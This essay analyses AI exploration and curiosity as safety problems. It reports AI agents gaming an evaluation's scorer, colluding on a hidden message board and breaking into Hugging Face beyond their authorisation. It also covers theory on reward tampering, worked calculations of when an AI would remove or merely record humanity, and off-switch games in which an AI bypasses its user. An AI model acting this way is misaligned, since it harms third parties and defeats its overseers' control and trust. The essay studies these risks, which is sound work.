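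The worst damage comes from actions that nobody can undo. A system can't make people forget what it has published from a file, restore a destroyed sample, or take back a drug that someone has already swallowed. Besides the immediate loss, a permanent mistake rules out what people could otherwise have done afterwards. Whether an agent can avoid such mistakes while it is still learning about the world is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on how thoroughly it tries to learn.

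### An agent that must try everything

Researchers often test learning systems in settings where an agent can get from any situation to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption and ask what happens to an agent that explores enough to become optimal.

Their agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. The value of a way of acting is the expected future reward, weighted so that the distant future counts for little. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the following gap shrinks to zero with probability 1:

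best value achievable from here − value of what the agent does → 0

This demand is modest in that "from here" lets an agent stuck in a trap count as optimal, because nothing it could do would get it out. But the demand is also very strong, because the agent can't rule out any environment in advance, however strange.

The proof also assumes that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning no way of acting that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent has pulled a certain lever 20 times without any benefit and never pulls it again. Another possible environment looks the same up to this point, but there the 21st pull brings maximal reward forever. The agent would fail to become optimal in that environment, and it cannot tell from what it has seen which of the two it is in. So it has to pull the lever again, and the same reasoning applies after every further pull. Cohen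 and colleagues prove that the agent must carry out every finite course of action again and again, in every type of situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose that one of these courses of action has at least a fixed chance *ε* of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent's chance of surviving *n* attempts is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, that limit is about 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500. The agent will certainly be destroyed eventually, unless at some point it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since almost anything that can act in the real world can also harm itself.

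The theorem is about the agent's own destruction, but the proof works for any event that the agent's history would reveal. For example, if the agent's sensors would record a laboratory fire, the agent eventually either causes one or loses the ability to cause one.

Cohen and colleagues themselves mention the most important reply, which is that an agent doesn't have to explore this much. An agent that maximises expected reward under its own probabilities may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In a version of their example, a known button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that this moment has already come and a one-in-two chance that it never will. Each reward counts 90% as much as the one before. Trying the second button once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 =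 0.5875, which is better than the known button's 0.5, so the agent explores at first. If it tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the button will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent never presses it again.

An agent that limits its exploration may miss a button that starts giving reward at step 200. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given the harm that unlimited exploration can lead to. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

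The theorem therefore applies to curiosity without a stopping point, which excludes the purchasing system. It also gives no timescale. If the chance of disaster per attempt is tiny, "eventually" could be longer than anyone would run the system. Incapacitation can also be harmless or even desirable. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. A solid fence that prevents a robot from injuring passers-by incapacitates it in the theorem's sense, and this is desirable.

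Current language models are also nothing like this agent. In published tests, many explored too little, and none came close to trying everything. The result is more useful as a warning against fixing this by rewarding exploration without limit. Cohen and colleagues instead propose letting a trusted mentor do the exploring.

### Experimenting on the reward

The other result, from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), is about an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards it receives and wants to find out what those rewards depend on. People might give it a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied with that state, or with the sending of the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the second idea, because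 a reward always arrives through some physical process and so always agrees with the last step of that process.

Suppose such an agent repairs machines, and an inspector marks each job as approved. The agent earns an average of 80 points a day. If the reward follows the approval mark, regardless of who makes it, the agent could earn 100 points a day by marking jobs itself. That possible gain gives it a reason to experiment, but to find out, it would have to spend a day marking jobs as approved without fixing anything.

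With 1,000 days ahead of it, the system loses 80 points by testing the idea if it is wrong and gains 20,000 if it is right. The test is worthwhile if the system gives the idea more than a 0.4% chance. The value of the information is enough to lead a system this suspicious of its own reward to interfere with that reward, even without malice.

Whether the test is worth running depends on how far ahead the system looks and how likely it is to be caught. If the system cares only about today's reward, the test is worth running only above 80%. Cohen and colleagues therefore discuss short-sightedness as one remedy, though they have concerns about it. If the inspector has a 10% chance of catching the test and shutting the system down for good, the threshold is about 45%, even if later tampering carries no further risk. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the test is never worth running.

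The argument applies only to an agent that plans far ahead and expects to get away with the experiment. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, lists related assumptions. One does not hold for a system that can perform only restricted actions. Another is that an advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent, in this case whoever guards the reward, at any game it is possible to win. On these assumptions, Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

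Another objection, listed among the topics on the page for Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. Reward during training strengthens the behaviour that came before it, but the finished system's goal might just be to repair machines, or it might have acquired some unrelated habit. Such a system has no reason to investigate what its reward tracks.

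Language models also start with information that the agent in the argument lacks. Their training data includes a great deal about what people want, and they can presumably infer that an inspector's approval is supposed to mean that a machine works. This would settle what people intended, though a system that can identify what its developers meant may still pursue the score.

### The breach of Hugging Face

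In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running on several of its models. Each agent received a piece of software and a known weakness in it, which it had to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models ran with reduced safeguards and that the incident was mainly the work of an internal research model comparable in size to GPT-5.6 Sol.

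OpenAI let two members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine what its agents had done. Most of this account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). From 7 July onwards, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart. Some had impossible tasks because, through a mistake in the test, the weakness they had to use could not yield the flag. These agents began looking for ways to cheat and discovered one another while doing so. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it.

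Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags, because they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They therefore started several large projects to deceive the scorer, interfere with it or learn how it worked.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. The agents were looking for data from other ExploitGym runs, stored on the company's systems, that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July they became able to run their own programs on its servers, and by early the next day they had accessed several private database records and private repositories. About 700 agents took part. Many stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

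The damage extended beyond Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, and they also took over a computing environment that a cloud company's customer had rented. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents entered other third-party environments too, and that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

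The main harms were intrusion and the use of other people's computers. The agents mostly avoided destroying things at Hugging Face. One found that it could delete or restart the company's machines and held back because of the ethical risk, though it went on using its illegitimate access. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

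The agents also considered contacting people and mostly decided against it. One asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, from an email account it had no right to use. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get past security. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans to what was going on, and none that did.

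### What the agents wanted to know

METR had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
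| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was to understand the scorer or get its source code for about 60% of the agents, and to find solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and notes that the two reasons were often hard to tell apart, since old records might also show how the scorer worked. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly motivated by understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected the opposite. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that the agents already had a way to get the answers.

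This is what the diagram test would predict. The score depended on the correct flag, the scoring rule and what the agent submitted:

correct flag → score ← scoring rule, with submission → score

An agent that already knew the flag had nothing to gain from another copy, but it did not know the scoring rule and could still gain from learning it.

Knowing the rule would also have changed what the agents did. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents feared, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They had taken a belief from a written source that was wrong for their situation, and they went looking for direct evidence. Submitting a flag was the obvious way to test the belief, but submission ended an agent's run, so no agent could learn from the result and try again.

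Some agents experimented for one another's benefit. Agents near the end of their runs arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted. Others risked failing their own tasks to test an idea that might help the group. Under the formula for the value of information, an experiment is worthless to an agent that will never see the result. So the formula can explain this behaviour only if the agents also cared about the others' success, and many of them wrote that they did.

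At least one agent made a calculation much like the purchasing system's. It had planned a risky experiment on the scoring process but called it off because it was already more than 90% confident in its method, thought the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases, and put the risk of ruining its task at perhaps more than 20%. In another case, an agent tried something that might crash its own run, and the other agents never heard from it again. They warned everyone not to repeat the test, whereas an agent that had to try everything would have repeated it.

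### Uncertainty or the task

The agents were trying to pass the test, and their ignorance of the scorer mattered because it stood in the way, so uncertainty alone does not explain the breach. OpenAI's early explanation, as Fortune quotes it, was that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A commenter on Cotra's post suggests a similar reading, in which a system tries very hard to complete its task and finds that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator help it do so. A less determined system with the same doubts could have reported that the task was impossible, though that report would presumably have earned no credit, just as most tests give none for "I don't know".

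But the task doesn't explain everything either. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and acted on a broad hope of finding something interesting to share. The agent that first ran its own programs on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even records of failed attempts "could have novel exploration". Another justified a piece of work partly by its "intellectual value", in METR's paraphrase. This looks more like curiosity only loosely connected to a purpose, though it may also be a habit that training rewarded, and we can't tell which from the agents' written reasoning.

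The agent in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument interferes with its reward because it can't tell what the reward is supposed to measure. The July agents, by contrast, knew what people wanted but were unsure how the scorer worked. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Better instructions might have removed uncertainty about what people wanted, but they would not have stopped agents that already understood the limits and ignored them. Telling the agents how the scorer worked might have removed their reason for attacking Hugging Face, but they already had the flags, so it would also have made cheating easier.

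None of this shows how often a search for evidence ends in harm. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. The agents also recruited and encouraged one another, so the attack is closer to a single case than to 700 independent ones.

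OpenAI also limited what the investigators examined, and they did not look at whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern or how it had arisen in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour. Even a thorough investigation of one incident would leave out searches that harmed nobody, because nobody writes incident reports about those. To measure how often agents exceed their permissions, a developer would have to run many agents separately in a closed environment, on both possible and impossible tasks, and count how many do so.

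## Judging the claim that a need for information would protect people

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information, and other people suffered as a result. Some people think a much more capable AI that needed to learn about the world would instead protect people, because destroying them would also destroy information. They give three reasons: people are interesting to an AI that seeks the truth, people produce data that a model can't generate for itself, and an AI that is unsure what people are worth should avoid doing anything to them that it can't undo.

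This discussion concerns a hypothetical AI that is powerful enough to get rid of people and has no affection for them. People would want an argument to show that such an AI would preserve their welfare and freedom as well as their lives. They could survive without health or a life worth living, and they could have all three without the freedom to run their own affairs.

### Musk's curious AI

When Elon Musk presented his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. His reason was that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*).

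Musk gave a fuller version in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and he argued that an AI can't do that unless it exists and is curious, so it will want intelligence to spread and last. If it is curious about everything, it will also want to know what becomes of humanity, which it can only find out if humanity continues. In his view, eliminating people would give it the material for very few extra robots, all identical, and it would lose the information associated with people. Musk calls this the best goal he can think of, but he doesn't claim that it is certain to work.

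The comparison with robots is the most persuasive part of the argument. An AI that already has a trillion robots learns almost nothing from one more of the same design, while humanity is the only known example of a species that built a civilisation. On this argument, people only have to be more interesting than whatever the AI would make from the same material.

That may still be too much to expect. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million varieties of robot. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon Musk Things*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likewise asks why an AI that cares about variety wouldn't make its robots different from one another. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another online supplement to their book, that even if an AI valued interesting things and found people interesting, it could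 use the matter and energy that people take up in far more interesting ways. Musk compares people with rocks and identical robots, but a superintelligence would have better alternatives.

Musk's defenders could reply that the AI doesn't have to choose between people and things it finds more interesting, because space contains far more material than Earth. People could stay on one planet while the AI filled others with those things. This is a reasonable answer if keeping people takes few resources, but it leaves open what the AI would do with them.

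### What happens to interesting subjects

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the maximally curious AI Musk wants would be dangerous. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He suggests the AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke them to see what they do. He does sympathise with Musk's motive, which is partly a reluctance to program one group's morality into an AI.

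Interest also runs out once there is little left to learn. Alexander mentions scientists who set up colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what happened, and went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. The knowledge-seeking agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter defined would likewise have no further use for contented people once it could predict how they behave.

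A system could also satisfy its curiosity by removing the thing it is curious about. Mowshowitz notes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Alexander imagines an AI that developers train by rewarding it whenever it acts curious. It finds hidden Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test of curiosity. But it may have learned to value knowing where every atom in the solar system is, and it could be certain of that if it emptied the solar system. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children. One that equated being interesting with being complex might replace people with random noise, a more destructive version of the noisy TV problem.

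These cases are invented, and Alexander admits that the last one is exaggerated. They show that curiosity is compatible with terrible outcomes, but not how likely those outcomes are. His argument about control is less speculative. If an AI follows orders, its owner can tell it to be maximally curious and then tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. If developers instead make curiosity the AI's final goal, it has no reason to stop when told.

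Musk prefers a gentler comparison. He told Patel that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. He expects a superintelligence to treat people similarly, observing them from a distance without actively ruling them, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of his October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson. Patel objected that people are also trying to understand the universe, yet they are not expanding the chimpanzees' territory. Chimpanzees are still endangered, and laboratories experimented on them for decades. The reserves exist largely because some people care about the animals, and an AI with only curiosity would lack that motive.

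Patel also questioned whether seeking the truth about one thing leads to concern for another. Physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so they must have been rigorous about physics. Musk answered that scientists who can't escape a system will do physics within it. That may excuse some of them, but it doesn't explain how rigour about physics would make an AI care about people.

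Musk once said he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. If that worked, Grok would protect people because it cared about them, whether or not it found them interesting.

### People as a source of data

The next argument starts from the better-established point that language models have depended on human writing and can deteriorate when they train on text generated by models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text written by the one before it. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers call this decline model collapse.

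When each AI model learns only from text the previous model wrote, rare things disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 100 mentions a certain disease, and each model learns from 100 sentences. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of those sentences mentions the disease, in which case neither the next model nor any later one learns that it exists. Over many generations, more and more unusual cases disappear this way, and the text becomes increasingly uniform.

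This suggests that an AI that eliminated people would slowly ruin itself. *Mitigating Solipsistic Model Collapse via Substrate-Dependent Epistemic Foraging*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers deliberately make an AI depend on people for novelty as a safety measure, so that it could not get rid of them without harming itself. The post offers no experiment, and the forum automatically rejected it under its rule against text that relies on language models, so it only illustrates the claim. An AI that only needed unpredictability could get it from random noise instead of from people.

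Model collapse is also much less of a threat if developers keep the human data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each round of training, the decline was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that language models got worse with each generation when new data replaced the old, but not when it was added to the old. They found the same pattern in models of images and molecules.

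They also worked out the difference exactly for a simple statistical model. If *E* is the error of the first generation and each generation produces the same amount of new data, the error after *n* generations is:

replacing: n × E

accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if each generation's data replaces the earlier data, and 1.55 times if it is added to the earlier data. When data accumulates this way, the error never rises above about 1.65 times the original. So an AI needs an archive of what people wrote to avoid collapse, but it can keep that archive even if the people are gone.

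The argument is stronger if it rests on the need for new data. An archive made in 2026 contains nothing about the inventions, customs or diseases of 2050. Sometimes a living person is the only source, as when only a car's owner knows whether it is already at the car wash.

But most of these facts are useful only to a system that serves people. It matters where the car is because someone wants it washed. If there were no people, an AI would have no use for the current limit on lead in human blood. An AI with some unrelated goal would still need facts about metals and energy, but it could measure those itself. Musk told Patel that future AI systems will learn by testing their designs against reality, since nobody can fool physics. AlphaProof already does something similar in mathematics with its proof checker. The need for human data would therefore mainly protect people from systems that already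 work for them.

Yudkowsky and Soares object more broadly in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In chess, a person working with an AI plays better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. Doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often make worse diagnoses than the AI alone. If an AI wanted diverse perspectives, it could design minds that differed from one another far more than people do and used less energy.

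Chess and diagnosis are weak evidence about whether people can supply facts that nothing else can, because in both cases the AI already has most of the information it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people would have to be the best way for the AI to achieve something it wants. That is a little too strict, because a source can be worth keeping without being the best if it takes few resources to maintain and adds something the others lack. But people would have to keep adding something, and the AI would have to need fewer resources to get it from them than in other ways.

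### Keeping the choice open

The remaining argument doesn't require people to be interesting or useful. It only requires that the AI can't be sure they are worthless.

The theory behind this claim comes from environmental economics. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on a natural area. The area can't be restored once it is built on, but someone who waits can still build later and will know more by then. Both papers showed that this difference favours waiting, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Someone who compares only today's estimates of the average costs and benefits will build too often.

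A small genre of letters to future AI applies this reasoning to humanity. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addresses an AI that has started to improve itself and may not care about people. He advises it to postpone every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe. The AI can change its mind after sparing humanity but not after killing it. It may later discover that it needs people, perhaps to simulate the human past and so predict what alien AIs are like, or to trade with aliens who value them. Turchin puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1%.

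Suppose an AI would gain 10 by removing people now, or 9 by removing them in a year. During that year, it has a 5% chance of learning that people are worth 400 to it and a 95% chance of learning that they are worth nothing.

removing people now = 10

waiting = 0.05 × 400 + 0.95 × 9 = 28.55

The AI should wait. It would spare people even if it expected to learn nothing, because keeping them for good is worth 0.05 × 400 = 20 on average. The option to decide later changes the AI's choice if the chance is only 2%. Keeping people for good is then worth 8, so an AI that thought it had to decide once and for all would remove them. But waiting is worth 0.02 × 400 + 0.98 × 9 = 16.82, so an AI that expected to learn more would spare them for now. With these payoffs, it should wait if the chance is above about 0.26%.

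One objection is that small chances of enormous gains can justify anything. There might equally be a tiny chance that killing everyone would be worth 400. Turchin replies that the two cases are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later if it finds a reason. This is right as long as little is lost by waiting, but some losses from waiting can be permanent. Turchin admits that an AI in a hurry to colonise the galaxy might take Earth apart for its material.

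Waiting is also risky if people might switch the AI off. Suppose the AI would lose 1,000 if that happened. Waiting is then worse than removing people immediately if the chance of being switched off during the year is more than about 1.8%. Turchin thinks this danger would affect a young AI's decisions far more than the value of people's atoms would. But he points out that an attack would increase people's resistance, and that a young AI would lose its electricity if it killed the people who produce it. By the time it could survive without people, they would probably be unable to hurt it.

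This is a good reply if there is never a period in which the AI can do without people but people can still stop it. Turchin thinks such a period would be very short and probably wouldn't exist, but he doesn't establish this. His argument also holds only if the benefits of keeping people always outweigh the gains from killing them. If they ever don't, and the AI acts on that, no later change in the calculation can help.

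Even if waiting is safe, it protects people only until the AI resolves its uncertainty and decides what to do. In the example, the AI waits for a year and then removes people in 95% of cases. A real AI might keep finding new questions and go on waiting, but a superintelligence would also answer its questions quickly.

### A record in place of people

An AI could also keep the choice open by scanning people, storing the scans and then removing the people, expecting to recreate them if it ever needed them. Turchin himself suggests this as a last resort, asking an AI that has decided to kill humanity to do it "in a reversible way", for instance by freezing people's brains or storing scans of them.

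Suppose a stored record keeps 98% of what people are worth to the AI as a source of information. The AI then gains 10 from removing people now and still has most of the possible benefit:

removing people with a record = 10 + 0.05 × 0.98 × 400 = 29.6

This is more than the 28.55 from waiting, so the need for information no longer protects people. Even if the AI waited and learned that people were worth 400, it would still do better to make a record and remove them, because it would gain 9 and lose 2% of 400, which is 8.

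Waiting is better than removing people now and keeping a record of them only if more than 7.25% of their worth can't be preserved in any record.

A need for information might protect people. A scan of everyone alive in 2026 doesn't contain what those people and their descendants would have done by 2050. A simulation could work that out only if its rules were right, and the AI would need real people to check the rules against. An AI that wanted to know how societies develop by themselves would also have to leave them alone, since people in tanks behave differently from people in cities. If this information were valuable enough, the AI would have a reason not to experiment on everyone, which would answer part of Alexander's critique.

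Doubt about the record makes this reply stronger. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the record will be useless, and otherwise expects it to keep 98%. On average, the record keeps 0.9 × 98% = 88.2%, so removing people with a record is worth 27.64, and the AI should therefore wait.

But the AI can reduce this doubt without waiting centuries. It could use its simulation to predict what people will do over the next year and compare the predictions with what happens. If the predictions were accurate enough, its doubt would no longer protect people. The simulation also needs only enough detail to answer the AI's questions. Alexander suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, possibly with people as simplified as the residents of the computer game SimCity.

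The AI might also find better subjects than an undisturbed humanity. To understand how intelligent life develops, it could study its own history or raise small groups of people under many different conditions. Human history happened only once, so it can't show what would have happened under different conditions. Defenders of preservation can reply that humanity is an irreplaceable clue to what other civilisations are like, and that studying it could take an extremely long time. That is possible, but the information would also have to be worth more to the AI than whatever else it could do with the same resources.

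The 98% is an assumption. The real figure is unknown and would depend on the AI's goals. An AI that wanted to understand every detail of human culture would lose much more by relying on a record than one that only wanted to predict aliens. What happened to people would depend on the AI's own estimate, even if that estimate was wrong. Like the overconfident purchasing system, an AI that overrated its record might see no reason to check it, and once people were gone it could not correct the mistake.

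### How many people, for how long and in what condition

Turchin estimates the resources a superintelligence would need to keep people alive. The International Space Station weighs about 300 tons and supports six people, but he assumes that a superintelligence could manage with 10 tons per person.

| What the AI keeps | Material it needs |
|---|---|
| Everyone, in space habitats | About 100 billion tons |
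| A small group of people | Several thousand tons or less |
| Only information about people | Several milligrams |

The first amount is less than one part in 100 billion of the easily available solid matter in the solar system. Turchin concludes that keeping everyone alive would use almost none of the AI's resources. But keeping a small group alive would take less than a ten-millionth of the material needed for everyone. If the AI cared only about information, it would have no reason to keep everyone alive unless the additional people taught it something new. Leaving people on Earth would require the AI to give up by far the most material, because Earth contains about half of that solid matter. Turchin hopes the AI would preserve the planet for the information it holds.

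The three arguments would protect different numbers of people for different lengths of time.

| Why the AI keeps people | How many | For how long | In what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds them interesting | A varied sample | Until they stop surprising it | Whatever teaches it most |
| It needs their data | Enough to supply what it can't measure | As long as its goals depend on human facts | Able to produce the data |
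| They may prove valuable | Enough to rebuild a population, or none if a record will do | Until it is confident of their worth | Alive or recoverable |

None of these reasons gives the AI a direct interest in people's welfare. It might treat people well if healthy, contented people provided better information, but Alexander's rats show how easily that can change. An AI that wanted to see how people develop without its influence might leave societies undisturbed, but it might also choose not to cure a plague or prevent a war, because doing so would spoil the observation just as an experiment would.

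An AI that wanted independent human data might also keep people away from AI. People who learn from AI and write with its help are a less independent source, so the AI could have a reason to deny them what it knows, including medical knowledge.

Turchin argues that the AI should protect everyone, not just a sample. He says every death is an irreversible loss of information, so the AI should keep each individual alive and look for cures for death. He adds that nobody can undo past suffering, so the AI should avoid causing unbearable suffering. But the AI could scan each person before they died, which would save much of the information with fewer resources. And past suffering is a loss to the AI only if the AI might come to care about it.

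Human freedom is the hardest outcome to establish from any of these arguments, and Musk doesn't claim that his establishes it. He told Patel that people will not control something vastly more intelligent than they are. The Business Times' *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* reports that he expects AI to leave everyone, including him, powerless in as little as five years. Chimpanzees in a reserve don't decide its borders. Similarly, people protected by a superintelligence in the way Musk describes would still depend on it continuing to consider them worth the space.

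An AI could also preserve people in ways that do them little good. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that valued people as historical relics might preserve their brains or keep a digital record of how their atoms were arranged. In the most plausible story they know in which humanity continues after superintelligence, the AI meets aliens and sells them a copy of its record of Earth, and the aliens run digital copies of people for their own purposes. They don't consider this a happy ending. The letters to future AI are therefore riskier than they look, because a letter that persuaded an AI to keep people only as a possible asset might lead to long captivity instead of a quick death.

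Turchin's letter also gives the AI a different kind of reason to spare people. He tells the AI that it may have misunderstood its goals, that its creators know the correct version, and that it will never find out what that version is if it kills them. He adds that trying to change their minds may damage the knowledge it needs. An AI that accepted this would have to keep people able to think for themselves and to tell it what they want.

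## Designing systems that ask before they investigate

Turchin's letter appeals to an AI that somebody else has already built, and that AI could ignore it. Designers have more options. They can try to build a system that needs people because only people can tell it what they want. They can also have a trusted person explore for the system, build a system that understands the world without acting in it, or write rules about what it may investigate.

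### A system that doesn't know what people want

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI system share a goal that only the person knows. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind the idea. The system's only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, it starts out uncertain what those are, and its ultimate source of information about them is people's behavior.

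Suppose the system advising the worker with lead in his blood is deciding whether to open his medical file. Opening it is worth 40 to him if he wouldn't mind, because he gets better advice, and −60 if he would, because of the intrusion. The system is 60% sure he wouldn't mind.

opening the file without asking = 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0

asking first = 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24

Asking is better because he says yes only if opening the file is good for him. His answer is evidence, and its value of information is 24.

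Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied the same choice in a more general form. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, a person can let it go ahead or switch it off. They prove that a robot that wants what the person wants never does worse by waiting, as long as the person always chooses correctly. If the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad, it does strictly better by waiting. They compare this to Good's theorem about free information, since the person's choice tells the robot whether its plan was a good one. Waiting adds the smaller of two amounts:

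P(good) × average gain if good, or P(bad) × average loss if bad

At 60% confidence, both amounts are 24. At 99%, they are 39.6 and 0.6, so asking adds only 0.6. If the question takes time worth 1, the system opens the file without asking. With these payoffs, it stops asking once it is more than about 98.3% sure.

People also make mistakes, which gives a confident system another reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose the worker misunderstands the question and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time:

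| How sure the system is that he wouldn't mind | Opening without asking | Asking, if he never errs | Asking, if he errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 24 | 19.2 |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 31.8 |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 35.6 |

Above about 93% confidence, the system does better by not asking, even if asking carries no penalty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related finding by Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, a system that works out what they want can serve them better than one that does exactly what they say. So a designer can't have both perfect obedience and the best possible results.

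Making the system extremely unsure does not solve this. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The design therefore needs good calibration, which many current models lack.

### What a question has to contain

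The original game lasts one round, and asking questions carries no penalty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes these assumptions. ("CIRL" is an older name for assistance games, and "corrigibility" means willingness to let people correct or switch off a system.) The paper describes a household robot that asks whether to switch off before picking up each mug or touching each cushion. The robot would never do anything its owner disliked, but nobody would want it. An agent that takes the owner's time into account will sometimes act without asking.

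In their repeated version, the robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot learns that this action was bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on and proposes the other. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot running. If the person says "off" when "wait" was available, the robot can conclude that nothing else is worth trying. The worker should likewise be able to say "don't open that file, but carry on" as well as "stop".

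The system may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical assistant with code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code is old or new, but only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer has. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
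|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. A user with version 1.0 would lose 1 on average, so they say no. A user with version 2.0 would gain 2 on average, so they say yes. The average over all four cases is 1. The pair would average 1.75 if the assistant ran old code without asking and asked only about new code. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the user even though they want the same thing and the user makes no mistakes.

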